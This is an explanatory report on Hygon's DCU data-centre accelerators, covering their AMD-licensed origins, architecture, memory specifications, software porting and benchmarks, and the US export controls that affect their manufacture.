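# Hygon's DCU Accelerators and Their Use in China's Computing Centres

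## Where the DCU comes from and what each generation contains

The DCU is a line of data-centre accelerator chips from the Chinese company Hygon Information Technology (海光信息). An accelerator works alongside a server's central processor (CPU) and takes over large volumes of repetitive arithmetic, such as the calculations needed to train an AI model or simulate a plasma. Hygon's 2025 annual report (海光信息, *2025年年度报告*) gives the full name as "Deep-learning Computing Unit", but scientists who program the chips tend to write "Deep Computing Unit".

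Hygon was founded in 2014, according to the stockbroker Zheshang Securities (浙商证券, 2022). It designs chips and pays other firms to make, package and test them. Besides the DCU, it sells CPUs that run the same x86 instructions as Intel's and AMD's. Its revenue in 2025 was 14.4 billion yuan, 57% more than the year before. Hygon reports all its revenue under one product heading, "high-end processors", so the total does not show how much of it came from the DCU.

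Most of Hygon's customers are server makers. Sugon (中科曙光), which builds servers and supercomputers, has the closest ties to Hygon. Its controlling owner is an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before Hygon's stock-market listing in 2022, Sugon was its largest shareholder, with 32.1%, and state-owned investors from Chengdu held a further 19.5%. In May 2025 Hygon announced plans to absorb Sugon through a share swap, but it dropped them that December, saying market conditions had changed.

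One market for such chips is the intelligent computing centre (智算中心), a Chinese data centre used mainly for AI work and often backed by the state. Hygon quotes an estimate by the research firm IDC that China's capacity for this work reached 1,037 EFLOPS in 2025, where one EFLOPS is a million trillion arithmetic operations a second. The estimate has no stated number format, which makes it hard to interpret because of how these processors work.

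### How a GPGPU works

A server CPU has dozens of cores, each good at working through one complicated sequence of instructions. A graphics processor (GPU) gives most of its area to simple arithmetic units and runs thousands of copies of the same short program at once, each on its own piece of data. This suits graphics because every pixel is processed in much the same way. Matrix multiplication and many physical simulations also repeat similar operations across large amounts of data, and a graphics-style processor used for such general work is called a GPGPU. Hygon classifies the DCU as a GPGPU.

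Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *A HIP-Compatible Accelerator Backend*, moved a plasma-physics code to the DCU and described how the chip organises its work. The CPU launches a kernel, a function that many threads execute in parallel. The programmer arranges the threads in blocks, and the threads in a block can synchronise and share a small, fast memory on the chip. The hardware splits each block into wavefronts of 64 threads, which step through the program together, so a block of 96 threads leaves half of its second wavefront idle.

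Wavefronts run on compute units, the repeated building blocks of the processor. Each compute unit has its own arithmetic units, shared memory and a fixed number of registers, which hold values for the arithmetic. Fetching a number from the card's main memory is slow, so a compute unit keeps several wavefronts ready and switches to another while one waits. These wavefronts share the same registers, so a kernel that needs many registers per thread leaves room for fewer wavefronts, and the compute unit has less work to do during the wait. If the registers run out, the compiler has to store values in main memory, which slows the kernel further.

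These details measurably affect running time. Fan and colleagues tried different block sizes and shapes on 11 kernels and found that the worst choice took 1.01 to 3.49 times as long as the best. Better settings cut one step of their simulation from 149 to 113 milliseconds on the same chip.

Peak speed depends on the number format. FP64 stores each number in 64 bits and suits scientific simulation, where small rounding errors accumulate. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 gives up some precision to cover a much wider range of values, which helps when training neural networks. Shorter numbers take less space and less time to move. Chip designers can also fit in many more units to process them, so a chip's FP16 rating may be many times its FP64 rating. A figure in TFLOPS (trillions of operations a second) is therefore hard to interpret unless the format is given.

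Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the card's main memory and the processor, sets a second limit on performance. Large accelerators therefore often use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which stacks of memory chips sit close enough to the processor for thousands of short wires to join them. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (JuZhou Team, 2026) describes training an image generator on 224 DCU cards and lists each card at 196 TFLOPS in FP16 or BF16, with 896 GB/s of bandwidth. At those rates, the card must do about 219 operations on every byte it fetches to reach its peak. Large matrix multiplications can do this because they use each number in many products. A language model answering a single user usually does far fewer, because it reads its weights from memory for each new word fragment and does a couple of operations with each weight. If the model filled the card's 64 GB,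 the card could read its weights at most 14 times a second, however high its TFLOPS figure.

### The AMD joint ventures and what the licence covers

Brokers tend to focus on CPUs when describing Hygon's relationship with the American chip company AMD. Zheshang Securities reports that the two companies formed two joint ventures in February 2016, through which Hygon gained a licence for the x86 architecture. Fang (方, 2025), in *海光信息（688041）*, likewise writes that Hygon started work on x86 that year with technology licensed from AMD. These accounts provide no legal explanation for the DCU's resemblance to an AMD graphics processor.

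In March 2022, while applying to list in Shanghai, Hygon (海光信息, 2022) had to explain to the stock exchange how its two ventures with AMD divided their earnings. AMD owned 51% of Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics, which handles production, and 30% of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design, which sells the finished chips. The licence agreement allowed the production company to sell only to the sales company, but it set no price. Managers therefore forecast each year's sales and gross profit, split the profit 1 to 4.35, and worked back to a price. They based the ratio on the "CPU and GPU" licence fees that each venture had to bear, which were $71 million for the production company and $309 million for the sales company.

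A GPU licence is therefore on record in a document whose accuracy Hygon's chairman and bankers vouched for, but the scope of the licence is less clear. Hygon gave one sum per venture for CPU and GPU technology together, and in that answer it did not name the GPU designs or the rights that came with them. Its risk warnings are consistent with a broad licence, because Hygon wrote there that AMD had licensed it "high-end processor" technology, a term that covers both CPUs and DCUs in its annual reports.

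Hygon also sold the DCU through the AMD ventures. According to Hygon, sales began in the second half of 2021, at a lower gross margin than the CPUs. To keep the 1 to 4.35 split, the production company received about 65% of the sales company's DCU revenue, compared with the usual 30–40%. AMD stood to gain from the ventures through a one-off fee, a royalty on sales and a share of the sales company's profits, so it had a financial interest in the DCU's success regardless of how much it contributed to the chip's design. AMD's share of the two ventures' 2021 profit was 226 million yuan, after losses in the two previous years, but the ventures had not paid out any profit by the end of 2021.

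AMD stopped providing technical services after the US government put Hygon on its Entity List in June 2019, and Hygon says it developed its later products alone. The licence stayed in force, at least until Hygon listed its shares. Hygon told the stock exchange that nothing had yet restricted its use of the technology, and that AMD had rights to whatever Hygon derived from it. It added that AMD was unlikely to use those rights because the two companies' designs had diverged. Hygon had good reason to stress its independence before selling shares, so this claim needs support from other sources. The ventures remained central to the business, and the sales company booked 11.7 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, compared with 14.4 billion for the whole group.

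### How much of the DCU is AMD's design

The fees show that Hygon licensed AMD graphics technology. The evidence on whether the DCU uses that technology comes mostly from people who program the chips.

Programmers write for the DCU in HIP, AMD's interface for GPU software, using Hygon's own toolkit, DTK. On its own, this is weak evidence that the DCU derives from an AMD design, because a company can imitate a programming interface on very different hardware. The hardware layout that Fan and colleagues describe is better evidence. Their DCU runs threads in groups of 64, called wavefronts, and has separate vector registers for values that differ between threads and scalar registers for values that a whole wavefront shares. AMD's data-centre GPUs of the late 2010s have the same arrangement and also use the term "wavefront", while NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32.

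*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, calling the DCUs in ORISE "HIP-based GPGPUs comparable to AMD MI60-class devices". AMD announced the MI60 accelerator in 2018. ORISE, the Chinese supercomputer used in the paper to simulate the ageing of reactor steel, has 7,086 nodes with four DCUs each. The paper gives its peak FP64 performance as 200,000 TFLOPS, or roughly 7 TFLOPS per DCU if the CPUs contribute little, which is close to AMD's rating of 7.4 for the MI60. However, each DCU has 16 GB of memory, while the MI60 had 32 GB. AMD's cheaper MI50, from the same family, came with 16 GB.

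Together with the licence fees, this makes AMD's GPU designs of about 2018 the most likely origin of the early DCUs. This is still an inference, because "comparable" may refer to speed as much as to design, and Han and colleagues used the machine but did not say they knew how Hygon designed the chip.

The case is weaker for newer cards. The 196 TFLOPS in FP16 that the JuZhou Team lists is more than six times what AMD claimed for the MI60, so the card cannot simply be an MI60 with more memory. Hygon says it has reworked the layout of its computing cores, added instructions for AI and designed a new cache system. This is the company's own account, but such a large gain in FP16 would need changes of about this kind. The later DCUs may well combine AMD's basic organisation and accompanying software with arithmetic units that Hygon designed itself.

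### The generations and the cards

Hygon's DCUs go by three sets of names. Hygon numbers the generations Shensuan (深算) one, two, three and so on, but in the product section of its annual report it calls every DCU an 8000-series model. Buyers and researchers mostly use the names of the cards, such as K100 AI and the newer BW1000.

The first generation is the best documented. In its listing announcement of August 2022, Hygon (海光信息, 2022) named Shensuan one as a product already on sale, and gave volume sales of DCUs as one reason for its first annual profit, in 2021. The dates for the next two generations come from a stockbroker's note, *国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* (2024), which is a weaker source. The table lists generations and cards in separate rows because none of its sources links a card to a Shensuan number. A dash marks a figure missing from the source.

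| Generation or card | Date or status | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak speed | Source and kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shensuan one | On sale from the second half of 2021 | – | – | – | Hygon, reply to the stock exchange |
| Shensuan two | In commercial use by May 2024 | – | – | – | *国产 CPU+DCU龙头*, broker's note |
| Shensuan three | In development in May 2024 | – | – | – | *国产 CPU+DCU龙头*, broker's note |
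| DCU in ORISE | In use in 2026 | 16 GB | – | About 7 TFLOPS FP64, by calculation | Han and colleagues, research paper |
| K100 | In use in 2026 | 64 GB | 896 GB/s | 196 TFLOPS FP16/BF16 | JuZhou Team, training report |
| K100-AI | Undated | 64 GB | – | – | Tsinghua University (清华大学), purchase specification |

In the last column of figures, the K100's rating is for 16-bit numbers, while the rating for the DCU in ORISE is for 64-bit numbers. The K100's rating is 28 times as large, but because the formats differ, this ratio does not measure progress between generations.

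Little is known about what comes after Shensuan three. Hygon reports that in 2025 it closed a project to prepare a new-generation coprocessor (its filing term for the DCU) for a manufacturing process. It also spent 714 million yuan that year on research into new coprocessor technology, which it lists as still in development. Hygon says it sells one generation while verifying the next and developing the one after. Together with the broker's dates, this would fit a finished third generation and a fourth in development at the end of 2025, but this is a guess because Hygon does not give either project a Shensuan number.

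The annual report gives more detail about features than about speeds. Hygon says that the DCU handles the full range of number formats and works with a switching chip that lets processors read and write each other's memory directly. Direct memory access matters for supernodes, which are groups of accelerators on a network so fast that software can treat them as one large machine. Hygon also says it has finished work on a protected mode that isolates data in a DCU's memory and encrypts data sent between cards.

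### Which memory the K100 AI has

Published memory figures for the K100 disagree. The JuZhou Team gives it 64 GB of "HBM3", the third main generation of high-bandwidth memory, at 896 GB/s. An unofficial hardware database lists a K100 with 96 GB at 2,400 GB/s. Capacity and bandwidth both depend on which memory chips are on the board, so either these are two different cards or one entry is wrong.

A server specification from Tsinghua University helps to identify the first. It requires at least two Hygon cards of the type "K100-AI/64G/400W/PCI-E 4.0". The JuZhou Team calls its card only "K100", but the 64 GB matches, so the team most likely trained on the K100 AI and shortened the name. However, the team lists the card's connection to the server as PCIe 5.0, a generation newer than the one in Tsinghua's specification. A buyer writing an order has more reason to get that detail right than a team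 describing a cluster in passing, and the team may have copied the rating of the server's slot.

The label "HBM3" is probably a mistake too, because 896 GB/s is low for that type of memory. An HBM stack has 1,024 data wires, and HBM3 can run each at up to 6.4 gigabits a second, which gives about 819 GB/s per stack. Reaching 64 GB would take several stacks, and four of 16 GB each should deliver more than 3,000 GB/s. At 896 GB/s, each wire in those four stacks would be running at only 1.75 gigabits a second, little more than a quarter of HBM3's maximum. NVIDIA quotes over 2,000 GB/s for the 80 GB version of its A100, which uses the older HBM2e.

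GDDR6, the cheaper memory used on ordinary graphics cards, is consistent with the card's 896 GB/s bandwidth and 64 GB capacity. Each GDDR6 chip has 32 data wires, which commonly run at 14 gigabits a second each. Sixteen chips have 512 wires, and 512 times 14, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes, is 896 GB/s. Using a pair of 2 GB chips on each set of 32 wires, a common way to double capacity, gives 64 GB. Hygon describes the DCU as having high-bandwidth memory in the package, which is evidence against GDDR6, but that description is of the product line in general and may not have been meant to cover this card.

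HBM could easily reach the 2,400 GB/s listed in the database, but it would need a different board. Hygon may sell such a card under a similar name. Until a filing, a purchase record or a readout from a working machine confirms this, the better-supported specification for the K100 AI is 64 GB of memory, probably GDDR6, at 896 GB/s.

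## How software runs on the DCU and how fast it is in tests

Most GPU software was first written in CUDA for NVIDIA's chips, so sellers of other accelerators have to give customers a way to port it. Hygon uses the method AMD built for its own GPUs. Programmers convert CUDA source to HIP, and DTK compiles the result for the DCU.

### From CUDA source to the card

CUDA and HIP programs have almost the same structure. In both, the CPU reserves memory on the card, copies data there, launches a kernel and copies the results back. Many commands differ only in their prefix (`cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc`), so a script can do much of the conversion. AMD's *HIP porting guide* advises programmers to scan the CUDA source first to judge how much work it needs, then convert the files and run the HIP version on an NVIDIA machine. On NVIDIA machines, HIP is a thin layer over CUDA, so programmers can check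 the new version against the original before they move to different hardware.

On a Hygon machine, the DTK compiler turns the kernels into the chip's own instructions. DTK also includes a runtime, which loads kernels and moves data, and mathematical libraries to replace NVIDIA's. In *HI-SM3* (2025), Dong, Wu and colleagues wrote a cryptographic program for both Hygon and NVIDIA chips and reported that the two sets of software correspond closely, from the runtime to the library functions.

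The similarity to NVIDIA's platform does not extend below the source code. For extra speed, programmers sometimes write in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, which does not work on the DCU. Dong and colleagues had to replace their PTX code with AMD GPU instructions. This strengthens the case that the early DCUs came from an AMD design, because a chip that only supported HIP would not need to run AMD's machine instructions.

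PTX can also cause trouble for developers who never wrote any. The plasma code that Fan and colleagues moved to the DCU is in Python and relied on Numba, which translates Python functions into PTX while the program runs. Numba's developers no longer maintain its version for AMD-style chips. Others had earlier tried to make that version stand in for CUDA on an AMD card, but functions were missing and the speed was disappointing. Fan and colleagues therefore rewrote the main kernels in C/C++, using only features that CUDA and HIP share, and launched them through CuPy, a Python library that supports both. Scientists can still use their old input files with little or no change. In the tests, the electric fields computed on the DCU differed from the original program's by about 0.05% at most.

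### Easy migration and what people had to repair

Hygon presents moving software to the DCU as easy. It lists good software support among the DCU's strengths in its 2026 report to shareholders, *2025年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案年度评估报告暨2026年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案*, and says that Shensuan three entered commercial use in 2025. After Hygon's engineers adapted three models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, the chip-industry news site Laoyaoba carried the claim that the models could run directly on the DCU without much adaptation because it is a GPGPU. The engineers mainly had to check numerical accuracy and improve speed, according to the report.

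Outside users report spending their time on accuracy and speed. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* describes how a team started with the vendor's ready-made installation of PyTorch, the most common software for training neural networks. Several operations gave inaccurate numbers or had no working backward pass, the step in training that works out how to adjust each weight. The team patched them one by one, checked the gradients (the calculated adjustments) from end to end, and then rewrote slow parts of the model for the K100 AI. Sugon's engineers helped, and four Sugon employees are listed among the contributors, so a customer without that support might have had a harder time.

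Hygon's claim about DeepSeek concerned running trained models, which needs only the forward pass. Even for this, software written for one DCU may not suit another. Chen, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, used an AI agent to get a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, working on the K100 AI. The agent started from the manufacturer's version of SGLang, a program for serving language models, which had been modified for the BW1000. It had to combine this version with the standard SGLang and adapt the result to the older K100 AI.

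Physicists had run into similar problems years earlier. *曙光DCU上的格点QCD软件* (Yang and Sun, 2022) describes moving programs for lattice QCD, which simulates the force that binds quarks together, to the DCU. Work on the main library, QUDA, began in March 2019, and its most advanced solver passed tests that November. In 2022 another of the programs still produced random errors during long runs. Hygon (海光信息) later told a physics conference that it had helped move QUDA and related programs, which total more than 200,000 lines of code.

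The industry seems to regard the problem as unsolved. The trade paper China Electronics News describes a joint laboratory of more than 30 companies whose first projects, begun in December 2025, aim to fix "difficult adaptation" and the lack of a common CUDA-like software base. In the same article, several Chinese chip companies say partners adapted DeepSeek's R1 model to their chips in as little as two hours or a day. Both accounts can be true, because a popular model built from standard operations may start within hours, while an unusual program, or any program that has to train correctly, may take months.

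### The cards on paper

The table below compares the two DCUs with NVIDIA's data-centre cards. The K100 AI row comes from *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report*, and the BW1000 and V100 rows from Fan and colleagues. Most of the A100 and H100 figures are from *Accelerating a Triton Fused Kernel for W4A16 Quantized Inference with SplitK work* (2024), but the A100's FP64 rating is from *LEONARDO* (2023), a description of an Italian supercomputer. The H200 row is from *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design on NVIDIA, AMD, and Emerging GPU* (2025). All figures are rated peaks, and a dash marks one missing from these sources.

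| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | Peak FP64 | Peak FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon K100 AI | 64 GB | 896 GB/s | – | 196 TFLOPS |
| Hygon BW1000 | 64 GB | 1,800 GB/s | 30 TFLOPS | – |
| NVIDIA V100 (PCIe) | 32 GB | 900 GB/s | 7 TFLOPS | – |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 80 GB | 2,000 GB/s | 9.7 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| NVIDIA H100 (PCIe) | 80 GB | 2,000 GB/s | – | 1,513 TFLOPS |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | – | – |

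The H100's 1,513 TFLOPS is probably twice what most programs could reach, because NVIDIA often advertises the speed of a mode that skips half the multiplications when two of every four weights are zero. NVIDIA's chips have had this mode since the A100. If so, the H100's speed without it is about 757 TFLOPS, almost four times the K100 AI's. The K100 AI has 63% of the A100's FP16 speed and 44% of its bandwidth.

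Press reports put NVIDIA's H20, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at about 148 TFLOPS in FP16, with 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. On those figures, the K100 AI does a third more arithmetic per second, but the H20 reads memory more than four times as fast. NVIDIA advertises up to 8,000 GB/s for the B200, from its newer Blackwell generation.

When a language model serves a single user, the chip must read all the model's weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), so these bandwidths limit how fast it can generate text. A model with 14 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 28 GB. A K100 AI, at 896 GB/s, needs 28 ÷ 896 seconds, or about 31 milliseconds, to read the weights once, so it cannot produce more than 32 tokens a second. An A100, which NVIDIA rates at 2,039 GB/s, needs about 14 ms and the BW1000 about 16 ms. The H20 would need only 7 ms, despite its lower arithmetic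 speed. A server with many users can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests, so arithmetic speed matters more as the load grows.

These figures are best cases. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) argues that a maker's peak figures set an upper limit on a program's performance but do not show how close it will get. That study ran every AI test of the B200 and B300 on two separately managed clusters to separate the effects of software from those of the chip. The DCU experiments below lack this check, so a slow result could come from the card or from immature software.

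### Early DCUs against NVIDIA cards of 2017

The first DCUs performed roughly like NVIDIA's Volta generation, which came out in 2017. In one lattice QCD program, Yang and Sun measured 538 ms on eight DCUs and 458 ms on eight V100s, so the DCUs ran at 85% of the V100s' speed. That program was written for the DCU from the start. Another, which they had ported from NVIDIA cards, ran at a quarter to a half of its V100 efficiency, depending on the driver version. They still rated the DCU the easiest to program of three Chinese supercomputer designs, and the fastest per node for their work.

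Results in cryptography are similar. Dong and colleagues tested SM3, a Chinese standard for hashing, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint. Their DCU had 16 GB of memory, 60 compute units and a peak of 6.5 TFLOPS in FP64, close to the card in the ORISE supercomputer. With 8 KB messages, it hashed 116,507 MB a second, compared with 123,002 for the Titan V, a Volta card, and 469,640 for the much newer RTX 4090. When they gave each card five times as many thread blocks, the DCU ran about 20% faster and overtook the Titan V, which did not speed up. However, the DCU's maximum power is 350 watts, compared with 250 for the Titan V.

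In a second cryptography test, Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *HI-SM4*, encrypted data on a DCU at up to 730.88 gigabits a second using SM4, another Chinese standard. This was 1.36 times the best earlier result on a GPU, but the DCU ran newer code, so better programming could account for the whole gain. Neither test is much of a guide to AI performance, because hashing and encryption use simple integer operations, not the matrix arithmetic behind the high FP16 ratings.

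### The BW1000 in a plasma simulation

The plasma port by Fan and colleagues provides a better comparison because they ran the same rewritten code on both makes of card, the BW1000 in a Sugon 8000 supercomputer and the NVIDIA V100. They simulated a laser pulse driving a wave through plasma, a method of accelerating electrons, on grids of three sizes. The times are averages per simulation step.

| Grid | V100, original code | V100, rewritten code | BW1000, rewritten code | BW1000's advantage with the same code |
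|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2452 × 512 | 216 ms | 164 ms | 112 ms | 1.46 times |
| 1226 × 512 | 157 ms | 109 ms | 90 ms | 1.21 times |
| 1226 × 256 | 80 ms | 52 ms | 50 ms | 1.04 times |

On paper, the BW1000 has 4.3 times the V100's FP64 speed and twice its bandwidth, so even the best of these results falls well short of what those figures suggest. This is probably partly because each particle reads from and writes to scattered points on the grid, and thousands of threads may try to update the same point at once, so the card spends time waiting however fast its arithmetic is. The advantage also shrinks on smaller grids, because the card has fewer threads to run and fixed overheads such as launching kernels take up more of each step.

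The DCU also benefited from tuned block sizes. Without them, its lead on what appears to be the largest grid would have been only about 10%. Fan and colleagues describe this tuning for the DCU but not for the V100, which might also have gained from it. They caution that their times compare two whole platforms and should not be used to judge the chip designs.

Adding cards brought limited gains. In a strong-scaling test, which divides a fixed problem among more cards, the time per step fell from 177 ms on one DCU to 94 ms on four, a speedup of 1.88, or 47% of the ideal. On eight cards it rose to 188 ms, slower than a single card. In a weak-scaling test, the problem grows with the number of cards, so the time should ideally stay the same. It rose from 45 to 65 ms on four cards, an efficiency of 68%, and to 125 ms on eight, an efficiency of 35.5%.

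The sharp drop at eight cards came when the job outgrew one four-card node and had to use the network. In the strong-scaling test, the share of time spent on communication, including waiting for other cards, rose from 20% with two cards to 53% with eight. Each boundary between neighbouring parts of the grid needed about 53 GB of traffic over the run however many cards shared the work, so adding cards reduced each card's calculation but not the traffic per boundary. Fan and colleagues did not repeat the test on NVIDIA cards, and they list overlapping communication with calculation as future work, so the drop may be due as much to the code as to Hygon's hardware or Sugon's network.

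### DeepSeek V4 Flash on the K100 AI

Users of a language model wait first while it processes the whole prompt, which involves large matrix multiplications, and then while it produces tokens one at a time. Chen and colleagues measured both delays on the K100 AI, first with the earliest version of the software that served the model correctly and again after their AI agent had tuned it.

| Workload | Time to first token | Time per later token |
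|---|---|---|
| 128k-token context, one request | 187 s, then 140 s after tuning | 112.70 ms, then 42.57 ms |
| 32k-token context, eight requests at once | 268 s, then 204 s after tuning | 195.96 ms, then 108.56 ms |

At 42.57 ms per token, the model generates about 23 tokens a second, faster than most people read. The 140-second wait before the first token would make long documents impractical in a live conversation, but it may be acceptable for background work. The tuned model still scored 95.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 66.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

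The same paper has results for the model on NVIDIA's A800, a version of the A100 for China, but they are not directly comparable with the K100 AI result. In the four examples it lists, the tuned A800 took between 21 and 34 ms per token, with prompts of only one or two thousand tokens. With 128,000, the model has to read far more stored text for each new token, which would slow any card. The number of simultaneous requests also differs, and Chen and colleagues do not say how many K100 AI cards they used. Without that number, the 42.57 ms cannot be used to check the card's bandwidth limit either.

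Tuning reduced the time per token far more on the K100 AI than on the A800. On the A800, the agent started from a public version of the model for that generation of chip and cut the time by an average of 6.7% across 45 workloads. On the K100 AI, it cut the time by 62% in one case and 45% in the other. The workloads differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the first working software on the DCU left much more of the hardware's speed unused than the public version did on the A800.

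### Training on the DCU

JuZhou 1.0 shows that a team can train a generative model on DCUs from start to finish. The part that turns noise into a picture has 385 million weights, which is small for an image generator. After the main training on its 224 cards, the JuZhou Team used 160 of them to distil the model into a version that needs four steps per picture instead of 28. The team tested the 28-step version on NVIDIA V100s, and it scored 0.70 on GenEval, which measures how well pictures match their prompts. The much larger SDXL scored 0.55. The repairs seem to have worked, since a model trained with badly wrong gradients would be unlikely to do so well.

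The team writes that its network helped the cluster "maintain high throughput", but the report gives no figures for training speed, such as images per second, training time or utilisation (the share of peak speed that a program achieves). It does list the batch sizes and the number of steps. The longest stage processed 2,688 images in each of 150,000 steps, about 403 million in total, so readers could calculate that stage's throughput if the report also gave its training time.

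Hygon has published one direct comparison of a DCU with the A100, and the A100 was faster. In slides from August 2025, Hygon reported that a neural network for reconstructing X-ray images trained at 12 iterations a second on a DCU and 18 on an A100. It put the DCU's utilisation above 90% and the A100's at 60%. Hygon does not identify the DCU model on the slide or explain how it measured utilisation. If the two percentages are comparable, the A100 had more unused capacity, and better software would widen its lead.

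Independent measurements of training large language models on DCUs are harder to find. The same slides mention an assistant for particle physicists, based on Meta's LLaMA 3, whose developers moved its training from A100s to the K100 AI, but they give no speeds. They do include a standard estimate of training time:

training time ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens ÷ (number of cards × peak speed × utilisation)

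Hygon calculated that training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens would take about 25 days on 1,024 A100s at 45% utilisation. The same formula gives about 40 days with the K100 AI's 196 TFLOPS in place of the A100's 312. This assumes that the K100 AI would also reach 45% utilisation. At half that, training would take about 80 days.

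## Export controls and who can manufacture the chips

Hygon relies on other companies to make its chips, so US export rules can affect it through the goods it buys and through the American machines and software its suppliers use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and publishes the Entity List.

### The 2019 listing

On 24 June 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon, Hygon and Hygon's two joint ventures with AMD to its Entity List, along with an army-owned computing institute in Wuxi. According to the Bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), Sugon was one of three organisations leading China's work on exascale supercomputers and had publicly acknowledged that its machines had military uses and users.

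The Bureau listed Hygon as a "significant risk" because Sugon was its majority owner, and listed the joint ventures because Hygon held stakes in them. It did not accuse Hygon itself of military work. According to Hygon's filings since 2022, Sugon holds less than a third of the shares (28% in March 2026), and Hygon says that no shareholder controls it. Sugon may have held more in 2019, or the Bureau may have been wrong. A listing legally requires reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a significant risk, not majority ownership.

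Anyone supplying a listed company needs a licence for every item "subject to the EAR", the US Export Administration Regulations. This covers American goods, software and technology, and foreign products with enough American content (for China, generally more than 25% of the value). The Bureau refuses applications by default and allows none of the usual exemptions for these companies. The ban applies to suppliers anywhere in the world (National Law Review, 2019). It does not stop customers from buying Hygon's chips, or Hygon from paying foreign companies.

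### The stricter rule for foreign-made products

The 2019 listing left a gap because a chip made in Taiwan or South Korea may contain little American material, even if the factory depends on American machines. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its control to many such products. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) attached a "footnote 4" to 28 Chinese entries on the list, including Sugon, Hygon (spelled "Higon") and both joint ventures.

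Under the rule for footnote 4 companies, a foreign-made product needs a US licence if it meets two conditions. First, its maker must have used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose major equipment was made with such technology. Second, the supplier must know that a footnote 4 company is a party to the deal or is involved in certain other ways. Most advanced chip factories meet the first condition because of their equipment. The Bureau explained that foreign factories make many supercomputer parts with American technology, so ordinary export controls would not stop the parts from reaching these companies. EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls* (2022) compares the provision to the one for Huawei.

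Footnote 4 applies to chips of any speed, whereas the general control on AI chips depends on performance. That control's main threshold is a score of 4,800, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. The K100 AI scores 196 × 16 = 3,136, and NVIDIA's A100 scores 4,992. A foreign factory that knew it was working for Hygon would need a licence even for a chip well below the threshold.

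The 2022 rule also restricts supplies for Chinese supercomputers, whoever buys them. It defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100,000 TFLOPS in FP64, or 200,000 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. ORISE, the supercomputer built with early DCUs, has twice the required FP64 capacity, so it would meet this definition if at least half of that capacity fits within the volume limit.

### Changes since 2024

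In December 2024 the Bureau placed export controls on HBM for all of China. The rule covers memory stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, which included every type then in production. Hygon's direct purchases from foreign memory makers already fell under footnote 4, so the rule mainly made it harder for Hygon to obtain HBM through unlisted Chinese companies.

The HBM rule probably affects some cards more than others. The K100 AI's memory is more likely to be GDDR6, which the rule does not cover. The BW1000 has 1,800 GB/s of bandwidth, which would take about 32 GDDR6 chips at the common speed of 14 gigabits a second per wire. HBM is a more practical way to reach that bandwidth, so the newer BW1000 is probably more exposed to the rule.

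A January 2025 rule requires chip factories to presume that a processor made on a 16 or 14 nm process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip. An approved designer can overcome the presumption, as can a trusted factory or packaging company that confirms the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Hygon cannot become an approved designer because its headquarters are in China. Its direct orders already needed a licence, but the rule makes it harder for any Chinese designer to order through a company that conceals the real customer.

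Other changes in 2025 and 2026 had less effect on Hygon:

- In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restriction in July. Hygon still needed a licence because of its own listing.
- In September 2025 the Bureau extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. This would cover Hygon's four wholly owned subsidiaries, which the 2019 and 2022 rules do not name. The government suspended the change in November 2025 for one year, so its current force depends on whether the suspension was extended.
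- In January 2026 the Bureau began to consider sales of chips such as NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case. This may give Hygon more competition, but it does not help Hygon's suppliers.

Hygon still described itself as being on the Entity List in its annual report for 2025, published in 2026.

### Where a chip designer depends on others

Hygon first needs software to lay out and check billions of transistors. Three companies with large US operations, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, dominate this market. An existing copy may keep working without a licence, but each new manufacturing process needs new design files and often new software. Hygon bought 203 million yuan of software in 2025 but does not identify the sellers in its accounts.

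A factory then builds the circuits on silicon wafers. Foreign factories need a licence to do this for Hygon, and the wording of footnote 4 also covers transfers within China. A Chinese factory using American machines could therefore need a licence too. The US government has less power to enforce this, but it can more easily restrict the factory's equipment. The 2022 controls cover equipment for Chinese factories that make processors at 16 or 14 nm and below, or certain types of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM.

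For a card with HBM, Hygon also needs finished memory stacks and a packaging company to join them to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have supplied most of the world's HBM. Packaging is easier to buy in China. Hygon says in its annual report that it has put together a complete domestic supply chain for packaging, but it makes no such claim about wafers or HBM.

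### Which factories made each generation

Hygon's recent filings do not name the factories that make its chips. The company says in its annual report that it withholds information whose release could harm it, its shareholders or its business partners, as stock-exchange rules allow. The likely factories therefore have to be inferred from dates and designs.

Shensuan one reached volume sales in 2021, after Hygon was added to the Entity List but before it received the footnote 4 designation. TSMC in Taiwan made AMD's MI60, the probable relative of the early DCUs, on its 7 nm process. Engineers design a chip's layout for one manufacturer's process, so TSMC would have been the easiest choice for a closely related design. Samsung also had a 7 nm process, but using it would have meant redoing much of the layout. This makes TSMC the more likely maker of Shensuan one, but it is not direct evidence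 of an order.

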